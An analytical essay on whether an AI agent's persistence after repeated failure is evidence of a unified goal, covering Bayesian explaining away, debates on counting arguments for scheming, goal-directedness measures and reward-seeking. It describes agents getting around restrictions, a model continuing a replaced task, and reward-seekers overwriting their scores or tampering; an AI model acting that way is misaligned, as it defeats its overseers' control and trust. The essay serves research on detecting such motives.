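Suppose an agent with a unified goal would persist through repeated failure with probability 0.9, and an agent without one would do so with probability 0.3. These numbers are only illustrative, but they make the argument easy to follow:

1. Seeing the agent persist multiplies the odds that it has a goal by 0.9/0.3, so its persistence favours a goal by 3 to 1.
2. The observer then learns that training rewarded the agent for continuing after failure. An agent trained like this would probably persist even without a goal, say with probability 0.8.
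3. The same persistence now multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

Statisticians call this explaining away. Wet grass is evidence that it rained overnight, but much weaker evidence for someone who knows the sprinkler was on. The table shows the effect on two observers, one who initially thought a goal fairly unlikely and one who thought it as likely as not.

| Chance of persisting without a goal | Odds multiplied by | A belief of 20% becomes | A belief of 50% becomes |
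|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 43% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 31% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 22% | 53% |

Explaining away weakens the evidence for a goal, but it is not evidence against one. In the bottom row, both observers end up slightly more confident of a goal than they started. Persistence counts against a goal only when it is more likely without one, as with the agent that repeated an invalid action in a simulated household until its steps ran out. If the probability of doing that is 0.05 for a competent agent with a goal and 0.3 for an agent running on habit, the repetition favours habit by 6 to 1.

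Watching the same agent persist many times adds little evidence that it has a goal. The observations are not independent, because a disposition stored in the weights would produce all of them. Ten observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8 in favour of a goal, would together favour it by about 3.2 to 1 only if they were independent.

The 0.8 is the least certain number in the argument. The mathematics of outcome rewards shows that training can make a model more likely to try again, but nobody has measured how persistent a model without a goal becomes as a result. Outsiders also rarely know which behaviour a developer rewarded. Someone who only assumes that training explains an agent's persistence should probably use a lower number, such as the 0.5 in the middle row. Persistence is then still modest evidence for a goal.

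### Goals as causes and goals as descriptions

The calculation treats having a goal as a fact about the agent. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) distinguishes two views of what kind of fact this would be. According to goal realism, goals are more fundamental than behaviour and explain it. According to goal reductionism, which Belrose and Pope favour, talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many heuristics that different situations activate, and people may find it convenient to sum these up as a goal.

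They were criticising an argument for expecting AI systems to scheme. Many more goals could lead an AI to behave well in training as a means to later power than for other reasons, so training might seem likely to produce a schemer. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of such arguments: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

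Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn addition. They describe a network trained on 992 sums of four-digit numbers. More than 10^430,000,000 functions fit those examples perfectly, and nearly all of them get other sums wrong. Yet trained networks generalise to new sums, so counting the possible functions is a poor way to predict what training produces.

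A defender of the counting argument could say that counting works for goals, because they are fundamental, but not for the behaviour they cause. Belrose and Pope attack goal realism to rule out this reply. In a later comment, Belrose called this attack "an argument in the alternative", needed only for readers who still accept some form of counting.

One argument against positing goals is that an agent able to pursue any goal placed in it would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal, and training usually does better by specialising. Another is that a represented objective may describe an agent's behaviour badly. For example, a hospital system might generate many possible plans for an operation, score each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and pick the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the room and never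 operate. It would not blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because the scorer learned from ordinary medical plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score. The system contains an objective and searches for plans that satisfy it, but it doesn't try to avoid lawsuits by every available means.

They also argue that goals are less precise than realists assume. A frog snaps at small black dots, which in its surroundings are usually flies. Its evolution doesn't settle whether it is aiming at flies or at dots, because both descriptions fit the snaps that helped frogs survive. Similarly, an agent rewarded when its code passes tests could be described as aiming to write working code, pass the tests or get a high score.

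Critics have replied to several of these points. One critic of Belrose and Pope pointed out that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights, so counting settings instead of functions does not imply that networks fail to generalise. Others objected that a reductionist could identify goals with mechanisms inside the agent instead of with its behaviour. A person who buys a ticket to New York usually has some representation of being there, which helps to explain the purchase. A network trained as a whole may also still have separable parts, since evolution shaped whole organisms and still gave them distinct organs.

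Belrose and Pope's best argument for treating behaviour as more basic than goals is that a goal cannot change without changing what the agent would do in some possible situation. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the goal is only a name for the behaviour. Even if every difference between two diseases showed up in some possible test, the diseases would still cause the test results.

The disagreement between realists and reductionists about goals matters less than it seems for explaining persistence, because both need the same experiments. A reductionist still has to predict what a persistent agent will do in situations that training did not cover. Belrose and Pope say that training data can contain conflicting patterns of goal pursuit, and that it is an open question which of them will guide behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

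### Clean and messy goal-directedness

An agent could also have something between a single goal and a collection of habits. Joe Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* describes a clean design in which a "goal slot" holds the objective and a separate engine works out how to achieve it, so changing the slot's contents would redirect the whole engine. In a messy design, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are skills or beliefs.

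Carlsmith links messiness to what philosophers call "sphexish" behaviour, after a wasp known for its rigid routines. A sphexish system appears to pursue a goal, but its rules stop serving that goal once circumstances change a little. Carlsmith thinks this is a matter of degree and that people are somewhere in the middle. They can plan how to do a task they have never seen, but they also reach for a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar. Good rules of thumb also have advantages. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency.

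On this view, a habit of trying again after failure could be one part of a messy goal, so it would be misleading to treat the habit and the goal as competing explanations of the agent's persistence. A better question is how much the habit depends on the rest of the agent's aims, for example whether the agent stops retrying when another try would no longer help.

Messiness also makes tenacity harder to transfer from one objective to another. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred loves the work itself. Bob is likely to do the job worse than Fred, even if he is just as able, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. Similarly, an agent's persistence at repairing code might depend on things it has learned about code, so it would not automatically carry over to a different objective.

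A messy agent may still be unsafe. Carlsmith points out that people are messy and still seek power. But scheming would probably require more explicit planning than many training tasks do, because a schemer behaves well only as long as it calculates that this serves its longer-term aim. Retrying failing code is not evidence that a model makes such calculations.

### Persistence together with flexibility

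*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) reviews a theory, developed from the 1940s onwards, that identifies goal-directedness with two features of behaviour, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it makes changes that compensate for disturbances and keep it on course, which is more demanding than simply continuing after failure. The biologist E. S. Russell wrote in 1945 of "the use of alternative means towards the same end".

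A falcon and a heat-seeking missile both meet the two conditions, because each can reach its target from different starting points and adjusts its course when the target moves. Skinner's pigeon does not meet them, because it kept pecking without adjusting to anything.

According to this theory, goal-directedness depends on how a system is organised now, whatever its history. A machine assembled by accident could have it, and a weapon could be directed at targets its designer never intended. So the fact that reward produced an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent has no goal. But the theory requires very little of a system. A thermostat qualifies because it compensates for disturbances, yet nobody would say it has a unified goal that coordinates its behaviour across situations.

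The theory also has trouble identifying the goal of behavior that fails. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse appears, its crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also fits the goal of catching a bird. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task presents a similar problem, because it never reaches an outcome that would show what its goal was.

Tugby argues that asking what the cat would do if a mouse appeared does not reliably identify its goal either. A cat waiting for a mouse might abandon it if the owner offered salmon at the same moment. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream, though it was not crouching there to get cream. Philosophers have had the same difficulties defining dispositions such as fragility by what would happen in various circumstances. Tugby therefore takes seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property, perhaps itself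 a kind of disposition, that explains how a system would behave.

If that is right, the contrast between dispositions and goals is less sharp than it appears. A disposition to retry whenever an error message appears would still differ from a disposition to do whatever produces working code. Tests can distinguish the two by changing the error message and the code independently.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

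*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively. One method it examines, from MacDermott and colleagues, measures how closely a system's choices match those of something trying to maximise a particular quantity. A mouse that always takes the best route to the cheese scores highly, and one that wanders at random does not.

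If a maze contains no cheese, no route is better than any other, so researchers cannot tell from a mouse's choices whether it is looking for cheese. MacDermott's method gives every mouse in this maze a score of zero, however determined its search. A similar problem arises when an agent works on an impossible task. Unless researchers take into account what the agent believes about the task, this kind of measure cannot distinguish a determined search from aimless activity.

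Specifying the goal is also a problem. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat it now or to secure it for later. An experimenter could in principle test each possibility, but the list has no obvious end. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do.

Examining an agent's internal activity raises the same difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers on the internal activity of models that had received either sparse or dense training signals. Xu and Rivera treated sparseness as a sign of goal-directedness. Using this method to explain persistence would assume that sparse reward produces goals, which is the point in question. If sparse reward can produce persistence without a goal, a classifier that detects the effects of sparse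 reward may not have detected a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system. This is a good reason to distrust a single score for how goal-directed an agent is. But researchers can still compare two explanations by how well they predict the same agent's behaviour, as long as they set out both sets of predictions in advance. To avoid confusing an agent's aims with its abilities, Everitt and colleagues propose first measuring what the agent can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best it could have done with those abilities.

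### Could reward have built the goal?

The most serious objection to the explaining-away argument is that reward history and goals are compatible explanations. The history explains where a disposition came from, and it may have produced a goal. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) recounts how Edward Thorndike's cats learned to escape from a box by pressing a bar or sliding a latch. Because they got faster only gradually, Thorndike concluded that escape and food stamped in the response automatically, without insight. Skinner likewise saw reinforcement as a form of selection that needs no intelligent selector. But a blind process can still produce something that has aims, just as natural selection produced falcons that hunt to catch prey.

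This objection is correct. Training that rewards persistence might make a goal more likely, whereas running a sprinkler does not make rain more likely, so the sprinkler example leaves out part of the calculation. Suppose that learning about the training raises an observer's initial belief in a goal from 20 to 40 per cent. Seeing the agent persist multiplies the odds by about 1.1, which raises the belief to 43 per cent. The observer who knew nothing about the training also reached 43 per cent, but nearly all of the informed observer's increase came from learning about the training.

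The important question is which kinds of training produce goals. One of the replies to Belrose and Pope mentions an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to play a video game. The coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a surprisingly small share of training episodes, just a couple of per cent, fixed this. Both ways of playing had earned the same reward until the coin moved, so reward alone did not determine what the agent learned. By analogy, an agent might learn to retry if retrying almost always helped in training, and to pursue the outcome if training often included cases where retrying did not help achieve it.

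### Does learned industriousness assume a goal?

Learned industriousness appears to reintroduce motivation into the explanation of persistence. In Eisenberger's theory, effort gains secondary reward value, so an industrious rat has come to value effort, which it did not value before. If a language model had an equivalent, it would be odd to call its persistence "goal-free".

Learned industriousness theory does assume an inner value, but valuing effort is different from having a unified goal. The value does not determine which outcome the agent works for, and in Eisenberger's theory animals do not come to seek effort for its own sake. If an agent created needless work in every situation, effort would be its goal. An agent without a unified goal can still be motivated. But a unified goal can't be inferred from persistence alone, since an agent can become readier to work for many different outcomes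 without a single goal that coordinates them.

### New routes to the same end

Neither learned industriousness nor the partial reinforcement effect predicts that an agent will invent a new way to reach the same outcome, because neither explains how the agent would know which untried action might work. The agents in OpenAI's 2026 incident did change their methods when the intended ones failed.

A defender of reward history can reply that training on many tasks also rewarded changing methods after a failure, creating a disposition that could carry over to new tasks. This explains why an agent tries a different method, but explains less well why that method is often suited to the outcome. A disposition to vary would produce many irrelevant variations unless the model also used its knowledge to work out which ones might succeed. A model that does this is representing an outcome and choosing means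 to it, which is a large part of what people mean by having a goal.

If training history explains an agent's persistence, that persistence is only weak evidence of a goal, and flexibility is much better evidence. Suppose an agent with a goal finds an effective new route with probability 0.5, and an agent without one does so with probability 0.1. Finding the route then favours a goal by 5 to 1. Learning that the agent also persisted raises this only to about 5.6 to 1.

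But the goal may last only as long as the task. The agent may represent the outcome its prompt specifies, then represent a different one when the next prompt arrives. Flexible pursuit of an assigned task is therefore good evidence that the agent has a goal during that task, but weak evidence that it has a unified goal across tasks.

### When many dispositions act like one goal

A large enough collection of dispositions could produce almost exactly the same behaviour as a single goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes "kludges" of motivations that together produce the behaviour training favours most. A kludge, a schemer and an agent that directly wants to score well could all do about equally well in training. If so, the developer cannot tell from training performance which one it has made.

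Local rules and a unified goal can still produce different behavior in situations outside training. Local rules should work in some unfamiliar situations and fail in others, whereas a unified goal should lead the agent to pursue the same outcome in all of them. Broad training makes the difference harder to find because it leaves fewer situations unfamiliar. If no possible situation could distinguish the two, then, as Belrose and Pope argue, the difference would have no practical consequences. For present agents, some situations probably can. In the task-replacement study, for example, a model could correctly state its new task and then carry on with the old one.

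### Does the explanation matter if the agent does harm?

An agent that gets around a restriction after an hour of trying causes the same problem for the system's owner whether it acted from a goal or a habit. Developers who want to limit the damage should restrict access and interrupt long runs without waiting to learn which it was.

The reason an agent persists affects which remedy will work. If the agent retries because error messages prompt it to, changing the cues or rewarding it for stopping on impossible tasks may be enough. If it is pursuing an outcome, it may look for another route when one is blocked. The reason also affects what an incident implies about future systems. Persistence that came from an unsuitable reward is a training fault that developers can look for, whereas a goal that outlasts individual tasks would be evidence for the kind of motivation that scheming requires.

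### Chomsky's complaint about reinforcement

Explanations by reward history also have a weakness, which Noam Chomsky identified when Skinner tried to extend them to language. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) accepted that words such as "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" had reasonably clear meanings in experiments with rats and levers. He argued that Skinner's terms were "mere homonyms" of the experimental ones when used outside the laboratory.

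In the laboratory, a reinforcer is an identifiable event, such as the arrival of a food pellet. In Skinner's book, readers could reinforce a writer centuries later, and a parent could be reinforced by imagining words in a baby's babbling. The reinforcing event did not have to reach the person, or even exist. Chomsky concluded that saying a thing reinforced someone had become a more scientific-sounding way of saying that they wanted, liked or wished for it, and explained nothing more.

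Chomsky made the same complaint about stimuli. Skinner held that if someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. But if the person had said that it was crooked, or that it clashed with the wallpaper, Skinner would have named a different property. If psychologists can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, they can't use it to predict the response.

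Reinforcement learning is in one respect an easier case than Skinner's, because developers can record every reward and work out which actions it strengthened. When a developer knows that successful attempts included many failed tries, the claim that "training reinforced trying again" has a definite meaning, and anyone with the records could check it.

The complaint is much stronger when people apply the theories beyond those records. When they say that a model "finds effort rewarding", they are using a term for a sensation that nobody has identified in it. Saying that a new task "contained the old cues" explains nothing if the only evidence for the cues is that the model persisted. Anyone who offers these explanations should name the cue in advance and show that removing it changes the behaviour.

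Chomsky also doubted that persistence always needs a reward. He observed that researchers work feverishly on problems that nobody else thinks important and that will bring them nothing. Monkeys solve mechanical puzzles left in their cages when the only incentive is the chance to explore and handle them. Psychologists could call curiosity the reward, but Chomsky objected that this explains little without evidence of curiosity beyond the behaviour itself. Similarly, a language model's persistence may not come from reward at all. The model could have picked it up from human writing or from its instructions.

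### Reward-seeking as a rival motive

An agent could also persist because it wants reward. Redwood Research describes a reward-seeker as an AI that chooses actions to get a high score on its current episode, which is the set of actions that share that score. It would keep working on a hard task because giving up scores nothing, and it would care about finishing only as a way to get the score.

Reward-seeking is one motive that could make an agent persist, but it is easy to confuse with the optimal-stopping explanation, in which agents persist because persisting earned the most reward in training. The two predict different behaviour when an agent can score well without completing its task. A reward-seeker that found a way to overwrite its score would do so, even if the task remained unfinished. An agent that had only learned the best policy for its training tasks might never consider this.

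Redwood Research considers reward-seeking plausible because it is a simple aim that applies to every training task and needs no further reason. But similar motives are plausible for the same reasons. An agent might care about the credit that a single action receives, which is equivalent to caring about reward when the only reward comes at the end. Or it might want to influence how the AI behaves once deployed, and give up some reward to do so. More specific habits, such as writing in the expected answers when a test is faulty, also raise the score but do not count as reward-seeking in this sense.

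In the proposed "honest test" for detecting a reward-seeker, developers truthfully offer the AI full control of its weights and training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that cares only about its current score should take the offer even if the developers then won't release it. Redwood Research warns that the AI may not believe the offer. Training it to pass such tests could also teach it to distrust them, or produce a motive that is harder to detect.

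Even if an agent's persistence points to a goal, the agent may want either to finish the work or to get the reward, since reward-seeking would also be a unified goal. In the OpenAI incident, some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others, which does not look like simple reward-seeking. They might still have been seeking reward if training had taught them to expect a shared one, because an episode can include the work of several agents.

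### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations in situations researchers could create. The last column assumes that two copies of a model had different training schedules, but that the same policy would have earned the most reward under both.

| Explanation | The outcome loses its value | The usual route is blocked | The task is unlike the training tasks | Someone else succeeds first | Training schedules differed |
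|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reward | Continues while the old cues remain | Repeats trained responses | Persists only if familiar cues appear | Continues until the usual sign of success appears | Longer runs of failure before reward give more persistence |
| Learned industriousness | Stops working for it, but still works hard for other outcomes | Accepts a harder route if it knows one | Works harder, especially at similar kinds of effort | Stops, because more work earns nothing | More effort per reward gives more persistence |
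| Optimal stopping | Stops if trying has any cost | Tries the route most likely to succeed | Persists as long as the odds justify it | Stops if trying has any cost | No difference |
| Reward-seeking | Continues if finishing still raises its score | Takes any route to a higher score, including tampering | Persists wherever it expects a score | Stops only if it shares the credit or can earn no more | No difference if it expects the same scoring |
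| Unified goal | Stops when the outcome no longer serves the goal | Looks for other means | Persists if the task serves the goal | Stops, because the outcome now exists | No difference if its beliefs are the same |

These are predictions of simple versions of each explanation. The entry for intermittent reward and devaluation applies to behaviour that depends only on cues, but Bouton's experiments with rats showed that intermittent reward does not always produce such behaviour.

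Checking whether an agent stops after someone else succeeds seems a particularly useful test, because it separates wanting an outcome from wanting credit for it. Suppose an agent has failed four times to repair a program, and another process then repairs it. Researchers tell the agent and let it run the tests. An agent that wanted a working program should check the repair and stop. A reward-seeker that expected credit only for its own changes might make an unnecessary change, or undo the repair and redo it. An agent driven by old error messages in its record might continue even after the tests passed. The researchers would need to vary the instructions, since an agent told to write the repair itself would have an ordinary reason to continue.

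Training two copies of an agent on different schedules is the best way to isolate the effect of past failures, but the result can still be ambiguous. A copy that often succeeded after long runs of failure might learn to believe that hard tasks can usually be solved eventually. If it then persisted longer than the other copy, it could be pursuing the same goal with more optimistic beliefs. If it still persisted longer after both copies were told the true odds of success and showed that they understood them, a learned response to failure would be the better explanation.

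Someone who attributes goals to an agent can also avoid refutation by redescribing the goal after each result. If the agent continues after someone else succeeds, they can say it may have wanted to do the work itself. If it gives up on a new task, they can say the task may not have served its goal. "Want" then explains as little as Chomsky thought "reinforcement" did. For a proposed goal to be worth testing, whoever proposes it has to specify beforehand which outcome the agent is after and what would make it stop.
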